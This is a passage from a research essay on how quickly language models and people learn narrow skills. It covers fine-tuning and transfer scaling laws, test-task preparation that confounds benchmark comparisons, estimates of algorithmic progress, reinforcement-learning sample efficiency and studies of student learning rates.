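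To produce those examples, Baseten built an evaluation with the customer for each task. A model drafted an answer, an evaluator graded it and explained what was wrong, and the model revised the draft until it passed. Most of the expert work presumably went into the evaluation, and the 15,000 examples came mainly from computation. The number of examples can therefore be far higher than the number of expert labels.

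More pretraining might also reduce the number of examples needed. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula of this kind:

$$L = E + \frac{G + A\,p^{-c}}{D^{b}}$$

Here $p$ is the number of pretraining tokens plus one, and $c$ sets how quickly pretraining helps. The top of the fraction is $G + A$ without pretraining and falls to $G$ with unlimited pretraining. At a fixed loss, unlimited pretraining can therefore cut the fine-tuning data by at most a factor of $((G+A)/G)^{1/b}$. With invented values of $G = A$ and $b = 0.2$, the factor would be 32. The forecast holds only if $G$ is zero, or if $E$ plus whatever remains is good enough for the job.

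Labeled examples from other tasks may help more than general text. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) combines the transfer law with the fine-tuning law to predict a model's loss in one field when it also trains on examples from others. Those examples count as some amount of effective data in the first field. The larger that amount, the weaker Patel's case that every field needs its own experts.

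Another problem with all of these formulas is that they hold the loss fixed, while employers care about the quality of the work. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss mostly goes with better work when the model and the training method stay the same. This is less reliable between model families: on some tasks, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but did worse when graded. Loss and quality can also diverge within a single training run. Loss on new cases was lowest after about two passes through the data and then rose, by 40–120% on the harder tasks, while the graded score held steady or improved. A tenfold reduction in the examples needed for equal loss could therefore be quite a bit larger or smaller for equal quality.

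### Tasks where size and labels do different jobs

Kirstain and colleagues found one kind of task on which extra examples did not make up for having fewer parameters. They compared their 800-million-parameter model with published results for GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, which was given up to 64 examples in its prompt. The scores are percentages.

| Test | 32 examples | 128 | 512 | 2,048 | GPT-3 |
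|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 68.2 | 72.9 | 79.1 | 86.3 | 72.9 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 65.0 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 85.4 | 77.5 |
| Finding the answer in a passage (SQuAD 2) | 39.4 | 55.3 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 69.8 |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 23.8 | 26.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 36.5 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 12.0 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 71.2 |

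On the first four tests, at most 2,048 examples were enough to compensate for a model being more than 200 times smaller. The examples did not help on trivia, but a larger T5 model did. The trivia score roughly doubled with each step up in size from 250 million parameters.

To check whether the question format was responsible, Kirstain and colleagues removed the options from the prompts of three multiple-choice tests. Extra examples no longer helped, even though the questions and answers were the same. The researchers suggest that a few hundred examples can teach a strategy that also works on new questions, such as eliminating unlikely options. Without options, an example that gives the capital of Micronesia teaches only that fact.

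Court formatting involves both kinds of learning. If the rules are in the prompt, examples can teach the model to apply them. If a judge's preferences aren't written down anywhere, each correction may teach the model one preference and little about the others. A larger model won't help much with those preferences, because its advantage on trivia came from facts in its pretraining text, and the preferences aren't there.

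In a small experiment on personal preferences, Lucca (2026, *Train After You Measure*) trained models on between 50 and 587 labelled emails from one person's inbox to make decisions about new messages. On three yes-or-no decisions, logistic regression, a simple statistical method that gives each word a weight, was more accurate than fine-tuned language models at every number of labelled emails. With all 587 emails, it was right 93.1% of the time, compared with 90.4% for a language model with 0.8 billion parameters and 89.9% for one with 4 billion.

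This study used one inbox, with a test set of 135 emails, and both language models were small. Still, the larger model did no better than the other, though it was five times the size. Pretraining did seem to help with the rarest cases. Only eight of the training emails were spam, and the regression never identified any spam, while the language models sometimes did. The biologist with 2,000 dots a year might similarly find that a simple classifier does well on ordinary dots and a pretrained model is more useful for the strange ones.

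The benefit of size can also shrink when the test differs from the training examples. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests ordinary fine-tuning on models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Its fitted exponents imply that a model ten times larger has a 44% lower loss on cases like those in training, but only 15% lower when the test rephrases the material and 21% lower when it uses multiple-choice questions. A developer who measured the benefit of size on familiar cases would overestimate it for a job in which the wording keeps changing.

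Some tasks may have no reliable curve to extrapolate. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) fine-tuned very small models (10,000 to 85 million parameters) on nine language tasks. Error followed a clean power law in model size on four of them. The power law fitted poorly on all three tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples, which is discouraging because most narrow tasks have far fewer labels than that.

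Ivgi and colleagues then used the smaller models to predict how well the largest would do. The predictions were within 3% on the four tasks with clean curves, while errors on the other five ranged from 1% to 17%. This was partly because some tasks need a model of a certain minimum size. On one test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, models with fewer than four layers did little better than chance. It was also partly because settings tuned for a large model made the small ones look worse than they were, which exaggerated the benefit of size. Today's models are thousands of times larger, so the details may have changed, but O'Neill and colleagues still advise trusting the direction of their own trends more than the exact numbers.

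### Examples in the prompt

A developer can also put the examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. The learning curve then plots the model's score against the number of examples in the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues speculatively estimated the curve's shape by treating text in the prompt as if it were fine-tuning data.

Their formula gives a model the size of GPT-3, with a single character of Python in the prompt, the equivalent of 370 million characters of Python training. A prompt of 300 characters, or a few lines of code, multiplies that figure by 2.8 ($300^{0.18} = 2.8$). Returns then fall quickly, and a prompt 100 times longer would multiply it by only another 2.3. If half of the pretraining text was code in other languages, going from 1 to 300 characters multiplies the equivalent training by 1.7, because the model has already learned more of what those characters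 could add.

Model size is a separate factor in this formula, so a larger model should start from a better position but gain the same proportion from each example. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated from models a hundred times smaller and datasets a hundred thousand times larger, so this is a guess about the shape of the curve.

On the four tests where examples helped, the model with 800 million parameters needed up to 2,048 fine-tuning examples to match GPT-3 with 64 or fewer examples in its prompt. If GPT-3 needed all 64, the smaller model needed between 2 and 32 times as many. That is a modest difference for a model 200 times larger. The exponents of Zhang and colleagues would imply a factor of between about 400,000 and nearly 100 million, depending on the task. The comparison is rough, though, because it involves two different models and two ways of learning, and fine-tuning GPT-3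 on the same examples might have worked better than prompting it.

Prompting has the clear advantage of not damaging the model's other skills. Zhang and colleagues found that training all of a model's weights on one task usually made it worse at learning from examples in a prompt, while LoRA mostly preserved that ability. O'Neill and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model for one customer's task lowered its scores on the other customers' tasks by 5 to 44 points out of 100. So a company couldn't teach one model 50,000 narrow skills by simply fine-tuning it on each in turn.

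The drawback is that the model doesn't retain the examples between requests, so every prompt has to include them. At 5,000 tokens each, 200 old filings would add a million tokens to every request. Five would add a manageable 25,000, but then the model has to learn from about as few drafts as the paralegal did.

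## Whether newer models learn new tasks from less data

The evidence that larger models generally need fewer examples comes from comparing large and small models that researchers trained in similar ways. Between commercial releases, a developer may enlarge the model and also lengthen its pretraining, replace much of the text and change the learning algorithm. A test of whether newer models learn faster has to compare models of the same size, so that size doesn't explain the difference. Even then, a higher score after 100 examples doesn't prove faster learning.

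### Starting level and slope

Here are invented scores for three models of equal size on the same task.

| Model | No examples | 100 examples | Gain in points | Gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 70% | 30 | 1.25 |
| Newer model A | 75% | 80% | 5 | 0.29 |
| Newer model B | 40% | 80% | 40 | 1.79 |

Both newer models beat the older one after 100 examples, but only B learned more from the examples than the older model did. A was already good at the task before seeing them, and even in log odds, A improved less than a quarter as much as the older model.

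A's head start could come from general skills that carry over, which is the jumpstart that Taylor and Stone describe, or from practice on this kind of task in training. Only general skills would support the forecast, because it is about tasks that are new to the model. Earlier practice can also make a model look like B if the examples only show it the expected form of the answer.

Starting levels have risen. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on every benchmark it used. On tasks they could solve, they used significantly fewer output tokens on only four of the six benchmarks. Output tokens aren't training examples, but the pattern is closer to A than to B.

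### Training on the test task

Developers can prepare a model for a test without showing it the answers. Some add question-and-answer data to pretraining, and others choose the mixture of text that gives the best test scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method. Researchers measure how closely a sample of documents resembles benchmark examples, train a fast classifier to recognise the closest 10%, and use it to keep the best-matching 10% of the whole corpus.

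Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much such preparation matters. They took 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023, about when developers' reports began to mention these practices. The tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Leaving out random noise, they fitted

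$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $r$ is the score from guessing and $c_e$ marks the compute at which models begin to beat guessing. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. The older models had improved far more, often from chance level.

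As a check, the researchers recreated the gap by fine-tuning some copies of the older models, which then scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than untouched copies. The gap disappeared when they then fine-tuned both groups.

They also changed the question format of two other tests, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). In the usual version, the test program gives the model each option separately and picks the one with the highest probability as a continuation. In the changed version, the prompt lists all four options and the model answers with a letter.

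| Difference between newer and older models, in points | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Usual version | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Multiple choice | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Multiple choice, after identical fine-tuning | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The reverse change on MMLU, from multiple choice to options presented separately, cut the newer models' advantage to 0.8 points. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests without knowing much more or memorising the answers.

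A trend line through test scores by release date therefore partly reflects a lot of preparation for the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured progress as the improvement since November 2023 in the best score at each level of compute. Giving the models identical fine-tuning made that improvement about six times smaller. The remaining improvement may be real. For instance, Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which used similar compute. By the corrected pretraining formula, the smaller model should have been worse, with a loss about 0.21 above the minimum, compared with 0.15 for the larger one. Better text or better training presumably made up the difference.

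But fine-tuning models identically on 100,000 examples can't show which learns faster from 100. Je and Raffel's learning curves mostly rose steeply at first and had nearly levelled off by 5,000 examples. A newer model that needed half as many examples as an older one would therefore have a clear lead after 100 and almost none after 100,000. The disappearance of the gap is good evidence that newer models' high scores don't prove faster learning, but only weak evidence that they learn no faster.

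### Three generations at the same size

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) comes closer to the comparison needed. The study gave 61 models the same fine-tuning for each of 24 tests, with up to 50,000 examples per test. The models included three generations of Alibaba's Qwen at matching sizes. The Qwen models ranked as follows on Natural Questions Open, a set of factual questions, with 1 the best of the 61.

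| Parameters | Ranks before fine-tuning (Qwen 1.5, 2, 2.5) | Ranks after fine-tuning (Qwen 1.5, 2, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57, 47, 29 | 53, 51, 47 |
| 7 billion | 51, 40, 5 | 16, 10, 13 |
| 14 billion | 50, none, 2 | 14, none, 3 |

Before fine-tuning, the newest 7-billion-parameter model ranked 46 places above the one from two generations earlier. After fine-tuning, the gap was three places, and the middle generation ranked highest. The largest model kept a clearer lead. This is one test, and ranks can exaggerate small differences in score, but most of the apparent progress here was again in how well the models performed before fine-tuning.

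Preparing a model for a task can also take very little data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other teams had trained further for reasoning. Those versions scored 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then trained all of the models by reinforcement learning, first on one labelled problem and then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. The gap nearly vanished, except for models that had learned by imitating a stronger one. The study compared variants of one model rather than successive generations, but it shows that a little task-specific training may be enough to turn a low score into a high one.

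A newer model can be harder to teach if its developer pretrained it for too long. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. After the same instruction training, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before this training. The paper also found that after longer pretraining, changes of the same size to a model's weights do more damage to its existing abilities. It found no decline from longer pretraining in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

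### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Several well-known estimates of how quickly AI algorithms improve measure compute or price instead of the number of training examples. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They estimated that the compute needed to predict standard test texts equally well halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

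Their method adapts the pretraining formula. They replace the number of training tokens $D$ with "effective data", which grows as algorithms improve even if $D$ stays the same:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{g_D(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the year, $Y_0$ is a reference year and $g_D$ is the rate of improvement. Effective model size grows in the same way at a rate $g_N$. Training compute is proportional to $ND$, so the two rates add up to the rate for compute. If all the progress had come from using data more efficiently, the text needed would have halved every 8.4 months, or every 17 months if half the progress had.

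Even a reliable value of $g_D$ wouldn't show whether newer models learn new tasks from less data. Ho and colleagues say they can't tell from their method whether models needed less text because of better algorithms or better text. Better text would help a developer without making the model learn any faster from a lawyer's corrections.

Byrnes disputes the overall rate too. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that the method behind it counts the same invention more than once. If the Transformer was $N$ times as efficient as its predecessor at the scale of 2018 and $10N$ times at the scale of 2025, the method would record a further tenfold improvement even if nobody had changed the algorithm in between. A commenter replied that the dataset includes models of different scales from the same years, which should in principle separate the effect of scale from that of date,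 though the results are noisy because compute and date rise together. According to Byrnes, Anson Ho has since mostly endorsed the criticism.

Byrnes divides progress into five kinds: changes to the core learning algorithm, methods for handling long prompts, software tuned to the hardware, better data, and new kinds of training such as reinforcement learning. Only the first is close to what people usually mean by a better learner. His estimate of less than tenfold improvement since 2018 includes a factor of two or three from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Five other well-known changes together contribute a factor of less than 1.5, and he allows another factor of two for tricks that nobody has measured properly.

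Another commenter thought this was too low, and pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023 used to reach the same HellaSwag score. Byrnes replied that Gopher's corpus had about 20 times as much text from books. Neither explanation can be ruled out.

Price is an even less direct measure of data efficiency. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between 2024 and 2025. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed about a threefold yearly fall to algorithms. These prices are for using a finished model. Byrnes thinks most of the fall comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. A small model made that way may be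 cheap to run because its developer generated an enormous number of training examples.

Forethought is unsure how much the data efficiency of training has improved, and it accepts that a large part of the measured progress may come from better data.

In a small experiment, *From Data to Knowledge* isolated one part of the algorithm, the network design. It compared LLaMA-style networks, a 2023 design, with others trained on the same text with the same settings. To have a 50% chance of recalling a fact, the 2019 GPT-2 design needed about 840 repetitions at the smaller size, compared with 240 for LLaMA, and 320 at the larger size, compared with 110. That is roughly a threefold improvement in four years, or an efficiency gain of 30–37% a year, close to Byrnes's guess of 30%.

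Accuracy on rare facts rose by only 3 to 4 points, a smaller improvement than the fitted ratio suggests. Two designs from 2024, xLSTM and Mamba2, did little better than GPT-2 and worse than LLaMA. All of these networks started from random weights, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a pretrained model learns a new task.

### A measured trend from games

The only long series of direct measurements comes from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) used published learning curves to find how many steps of play each algorithm needed to reach a fixed score. He defined efficiency as one divided by that number, then fitted an exponential curve to the best result available at each date.

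On 57 Atari video games, efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the target score. In simulated robot tasks, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the algorithm received exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months when it received only images, though over a shorter period. Meanwhile, the data used by the most ambitious Atari projects grew from 200 million frames per game in 2015, about 39 days of play, to 90 billion, or nearly 48 years. Dorner attributes roughly half of the improvement in scores to this extra play.

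Many of the gains in efficiency came from reusing each observation for several updates. Some came from tuning existing algorithms. When researchers retuned one called Rainbow to learn from little play, its efficiency rose more than tenfold without any new idea. Part of the trend may therefore reflect growing interest in the problem, and tuning can't keep producing gains at the same rate. Dorner also warns against extending the curves, one of which implied that within six and a half years a simulated robot would learn to walk from a single step of experience.

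Nobody seems to have published an extension of Dorner's series, but later results allow a rough one. Researchers moved to Atari 100k, a set of 26 games that allows about two hours of play, or 400,000 frames, per game (*Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions*, 2023). *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reported an agent, BBF, that exceeded human scores within that limit. DQN, the 2015 agent at the start of the series, trained on 500 times as many frames. A 500-fold gain in a little over eight years is one doubling every 11 months, the same as Dorner's estimate for matching DQN's score.

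The agreement is partly luck, because the 26 games are among the easier ones and BBF's designers built it for this limit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, still listed BBF as the record holder. The trend also depends on how much play is allowed. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, found that the algorithms that do best with little data do not always do best with a lot.

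According to the same overview, BBF's most important change was a larger network, whereas Dorner had found little connection between efficiency and network size. So even this trend now reflects both better algorithms and larger networks. Its agents also learn each game from random weights. Dorner's curves show that researchers can make learning algorithms much more data-efficient when they compete to do so, but language-model developers mostly don't compete on data efficiency.

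### A clean test

To measure the trend for language models, researchers would take models of about the same size from successive years, preferably from one developer, and teach them tasks that specialists wrote after the last model's training ended. Every model would get the same examples, in sets of 10, 30, 100 and 300, and the same budget for choosing training settings. Each model would need its own learning rate, because results from Springer and colleagues suggest that a rate that suits an older model may damage a newer one.

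The newer models in the MMLU study had an advantage because they knew the form of the test, and they would have had the same advantage on new multiple-choice questions. A fair comparison therefore needs more than recent tasks. Researchers should either invent unfamiliar forms of task or first train every model on the form, using unrelated content. They should also train each model on several randomly drawn sets of examples, because the results can depend on which examples are used. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on different collections of about 1,000 mathematics examples, its accuracy varied by more than 16%.

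The results should report the score without examples separately from the improvement with examples, because a higher score without examples in newer models would support the forecast itself, while a faster improvement would support only the weaker claim. If efficiency doubled between two generations, the newer model would do as well with 100 examples as the older one with 200. On curves like Je and Raffel's, the newer model would then score about 8 points higher than the older one when both have 100 examples, a difference large enough to detect across a few dozen tasks.

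Newer models are trained on more and better text with better algorithms, so this test would still measure the combined effect of all three. That is enough for a company deciding how many labeled examples to buy. To isolate the effect of the algorithm, researchers would have to pretrain old and new designs on the same text, as *From Data to Knowledge* did on a small scale.

No published study seems to meet all these conditions. The Qwen comparison matches sizes and fine-tuning, but it uses old tests and reports only final scores. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, has newer tasks, but companies rarely publish the sizes of the models they enter.

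The main expense of this experiment would be labeling the data. With 1,000 training examples and 500 test cases for each of 30 tasks, specialists would have to write 45,000 answers. At ten minutes each and $100 an hour, that would cost $750,000. The computing is feasible, since testing four models on every task, with four sizes of training set and three random draws, would take 1,440 fine-tuned models, and Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt produced 1,464.

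## How quickly people learn narrow skills

The paralegal who learned a court's formatting rules from five corrected drafts was invented, but researchers have measured similar learning in thousands of students. After a lesson, a typical student needs seven or eight practice attempts with feedback to get one small piece of a skill right 80% of the time. This estimate depends on how finely researchers divide the skill, which attempts they include and what kind of curve they fit to the data.

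### The power law of practice and its rival

Psychologists first fitted practice curves to speed, because people keep getting faster long after they have stopped making mistakes. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued that the time a task takes follows a power law across almost all human tasks:

$$T(N) = A + B\,N^{-c}$$

Here $T(N)$ is the time taken on attempt $N$, $A$ is the time that no amount of practice removes, $B$ is the extra time on the first attempt, and $c$ sets how quickly the extra time shrinks. If $A$ is zero, $c$ is 0.4 and the first attempt takes 60 seconds, then the tenth takes 24 seconds, the hundredth 9.5 and the thousandth 3.8. E. R. F. W. Crossman was one of the law's early champions. Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019), in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*, say that data on cigar rolling helped persuade him.

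The rival formula is an exponential:

$$T(N) = A + B\,e^{-cN}$$

Under the exponential, each attempt removes the same fraction of the remaining extra time, so every halving of that time takes the same number of further attempts. The two formulas' predictions differ most late in practice. Under the power law with $c = 0.4$, a learner needs 5.7 times as many total attempts each time the extra time halves.

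In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued that individuals usually improve along an exponential curve, and that the power law appears when researchers average over people. For example, two learners might each start with 10 seconds of extra time, with one losing half of what remains on every attempt and the other losing 10%. Their average extra time falls by 30% on the first attempt but by only 10% on the eleventh, because by then the faster learner has almost none left. The average shows slowing progress even though each learner's rate stays the same.

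With many learners the result can be an exact power function. If their rates $c$ follow a gamma distribution (a common skewed bell shape) with shape $k$ and rate $r$, the average of $e^{-cN}$ is

$$\left(1+\frac{N}{r}\right)^{-k}$$

In *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018), Evans, Brown and colleagues accept that averaging produced the power law, but they point out that the power law and the exponential both assume people improve fastest at the beginning. Sometimes people improve slowly at first and then speed up. A delayed exponential, which allows for a slow start, fit best in a clear majority of the types of experiment they examined.

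### Seven attempts per piece of knowledge

These laws describe speed, but a model's learning curve usually shows accuracy. The main evidence on accuracy comes from *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023), which analyses 1.3 million observations of 6,946 learners. Its 27 datasets came from online practice systems and covered 12 courses in mathematics, science and languages, from late elementary school to college.

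The researchers treated each course as a set of knowledge components, small pieces of skill that students seem to learn separately. To work out 30 − 2 × 8, for instance, a student has to know that multiplication comes first. Working from left to right gives the right answer for 2 × 8 − 30, so its first step may need a different component. When several ways of dividing a course were available, the researchers used the one that best predicted students' answers.

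Every task that uses a component is one opportunity to practise it. Only the student's first try counts towards the score, and asking for a hint counts as an error. The software then gives feedback and requires, or strongly encourages, the student to enter or see a correct answer before moving on. Because the tasks vary, each score mostly measures performance on new cases, as a model's score does.

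The researchers fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates an overall trend together with individual departures from it. Let $p$ be the chance that student $i$ succeeds on a task that uses component $k$, and let $T$ be the number of earlier opportunities that student has had to practise that component. Then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (\theta + \theta_i + \beta_k) + (\delta + \delta_i + \gamma_k)\,T$$

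The first bracket is the starting level and the second is the learning rate. The terms $\theta$ and $\delta$ describe the typical student and component in a dataset. The others measure how far this student ($\theta_i$, $\delta_i$) and this component ($\beta_k$, $\gamma_k$) differ from typical. The model assumes that these differences follow a bell curve, so it pulls a student's estimates towards the average when there is little data on that student. In one dataset half the students gave seven answers or fewer, so their estimated rates are all close to the average.

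The median starting level was 65% correct, even though students had usually already had lectures or readings. The median learning rate was 0.09 log odds per opportunity, which the researchers round to 0.1. At 65% correct, that is a gain of a little over two percentage points per attempt. To find how many attempts a student needs to reach 80%, take the difference in log odds and divide by 0.1:

| Starting accuracy | Starting log odds | Gap to 80% (1.39) | Attempts at 0.1 each | Published median |
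|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.19 | 12 | 13.1 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 0.77 | 8 | 7.2 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.29 | 3 | 3.7 |

The published figures differ slightly because Koedinger and colleagues calculated the number separately for each dataset and then took the median. The mean was 12.3, so students in some datasets needed far more practice than the median. They also left out two datasets in which students started above 80%.

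An accuracy of 80% is too low for a working paralegal, because it means getting one caption in five wrong. If progress continues at the same rate on the log-odds scale, going from 80% to 90% would take another eight attempts, and reaching 95% another seven or eight. Going from 65% to 95% would take about 23 attempts in all.

The researchers had hoped to identify fast learners and study them, but were surprised to find that students differed little in learning rate. A typical slower learner needed 7.9 attempts to reach 80%, and a typical faster one needed 6.9. Learning rates for the middle half of students spanned a range of 0.018 log odds per attempt. The same range for knowledge components was 0.132, about seven times as large, so how quickly someone learned depended much more on the skill than on the person.

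They also tried replacing the number of opportunities with the calendar time since a student first met the component. Calendar time gave the best predictions in only one of the 20 datasets where they could test it, which supports counting opportunities rather than days.

### What the learning rate leaves out

Justin Skycak, who has taught accelerated mathematics classes, objects in *Critique of Paper* that two students with nearly equal learning rates can need very different amounts of practice. Skycak uses the study's figures for students in the upper and lower halves. The student in the upper half starts at 75% and reaches 80% after about 3.5 questions, a learning rate of 0.08. The student in the lower half starts at 55% and needs 13 questions to reach 80%, a rate of 0.09. Most people would call the first student a faster learner, but that student is slightly slower by this measure.

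Koedinger and colleagues suggest that the first student started at 75% because of earlier practice, such as discussing fractions with a parent while making pancakes. They cite research on mental rotation in which the curves of children and adults matched once the researchers assumed that the adults had practised about 2,000 more times. Skycak instead thinks some students learn more from the same explanation. The data can't settle this, because recording began after the lesson. Koedinger and colleagues propose counting students' relevant experiences before a course begins, which would be a good test but hard to carry out.

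Skycak's other criticism is less convincing. He says that students at the 75th percentile learn twice as fast, in log odds, as those at the 25th. The two rates differ by 0.018 around a median of 0.09, so the faster students learn only about 1.2 times as fast.

In *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* (2024), Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali repeated the analysis on over 15,000 students who used MATHia, tutoring software made by the researchers' employer. They again found that students varied little in learning rate, but the average rates in their six mathematics topics ranged from 0.16 to 0.48 log odds per attempt, well above 0.1. At those rates, going from 65% to 80% takes two to five attempts. They warn that the statistical model is new and that they had trouble using it to estimate where students started. In one topic, the 95% confidence interval for the typical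 starting score ran from 66% to 94%.

*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports a similar pattern in college chemistry, based on more than 612,000 interactions with an online course at two-year colleges. Students' initial knowledge varied widely, but their learning rate hardly depended on how well prepared they were in mathematics.

All of this evidence comes from students using well-designed software. According to KQED's *A group of scientists set out to study quick learners*, Koedinger expects learning rates to differ more among students working with pencil and paper, because some are better at checking their own work and seeking guidance.

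### Which attempts to count

A more basic problem is that students don't all practise the same amount. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, refitted the same model to 26 of the original 27 datasets. The sequence of attempts by one student at one component ranged in length from a handful to more than 300. In one online college course, the 16% of sequences with more than ten attempts supplied 80% of the observations and so dominated the fit.

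In the 20 datasets where the comparison was possible, Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts in each sequence. The estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in starting levels barely changed. The median learning rate rose from 0.088 to 0.126. At the higher rate, going from 65% to 80% takes about six attempts instead of nine.

A likely reason is that real learning curves flatten while the model fits a straight line. A line through the steep beginning has a higher slope than one that also covers the flat part. Many tutoring systems also let students stop once they master a component, so the long sequences come disproportionately from struggling students. In a middle-school geometry dataset, the rate was 0.284 in sequences of up to ten attempts and 0.127 in longer ones. In a college computing course, the rates were 0.157 and 0.013. At those rates,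 getting from 65% to 80% takes five attempts in the shorter sequences and about 59 in the longer ones.

Dropout can also push the estimate the other way. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* follows Chinese pupils as they practised musical pitches. Average accuracy rose from 65.6% on the first attempt to 70.4% on the fifth, but reached only 72.7% on the thirtieth. If the early gains in log odds had continued at the same pace, it would have reached about 90% by then. Some of the gain after the fifth attempt may also come from weaker pupils dropping out.

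Lee and colleagues don't claim that students really learn at very different rates, since their fits also depend on which attempts they kept. For a comparison with models, the average rate matters more than the spread between students, but it is also uncertain. Most reported averages for early practice are between about 0.1 and 0.5 log odds per attempt, and later gains can be close to zero.

### Narrow is not the same as quick

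A few attempts are enough to learn one component, but most useful skills contain many. The datasets that Lee and colleagues reanalysed had between 4 and 194 components each. If court formatting had 40 components and every draft used all of them, eight corrected drafts would give a new paralegal eight attempts at each. But if a rule about sealed exhibits came up in only one filing in ten, the paralegal would need about 80 filings to get eight attempts at it.

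Students in Skycak's calculus class spent about an hour every school day on mathematics for three years, going from pre-algebra to a university-level calculus exam. At about 180 school days a year, that is roughly 540 hours. For calculus alone, they did about 300 lessons of ten questions each and 300 reviews of three questions, or nearly 4,000 questions. The five students' average exam score was 3.6 out of 5.

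That works out at 13 questions per lesson, close to what Koedinger and colleagues found for students who started at 55%. The match is only rough, because a lesson may contain more than one component, but it suggests that a long apprenticeship can consist of hundreds of components, each learned with little practice.

Skycak also tutored a boy who scored a 5 on the same exam after an hour of conversation a week and about 400 problems, a tenth as many. This is one exceptional student, who had already been discussing mathematics with Skycak every week for three years. Still, his result is hard to explain if everyone learns equally fast from the same teaching.

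Anderson (1982) estimated that reaching reasonable proficiency in any significant cognitive skill takes at least 100 hours of learning and practice. The psychologist Anders Ericsson estimated that high-level expertise takes about 10,000 hours, which is four to six years at the pace of professional StarCraft players. So when a developer hires experts to teach a model their job, the fair comparison may be with a person's years of training rather than a few corrected drafts.

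### Putting people and models on one plot

The human studies state gains per attempt, whereas model curves usually have the logarithm of the number of examples along the bottom. Converting both scores to log odds makes the difference easier to see. If $n$ is the number of attempts or examples, a person who gains a constant amount per attempt follows

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bn$$

A model that gains a constant amount each time its data doubles follows

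$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + c\ln n$$

Taking exponentials gives the odds of an error, $(1-p)/p$. These are $e^{-a}e^{-bn}$ for the person, which is an exponential, and $e^{-a}n^{-c}$ for the model, which is a power law. The old argument over whether human practice follows an exponential or a power law is therefore equivalent to asking whether a learner's log-odds form a straight line when plotted against $n$ or against $\log n$.

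The shape of people's learning curves isn't settled. Koedinger and colleagues assume that improvement is linear in the number of attempts, but Lee and colleagues describe curves that flatten, which counts against that assumption. *The time course of stimulus-specific perceptual learning*, a study of visual learning, found that average accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of practice trials, as it often does for models.

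Je and Raffel's median scores supply a model curve to convert:

| Examples | 0 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 49% | 67% | 78% | 87% | 94% |
| Log odds | −0.04 | 0.71 | 1.27 | 1.90 | 2.75 |
| Gain per example since previous column | – | 0.015 | 0.0037 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |

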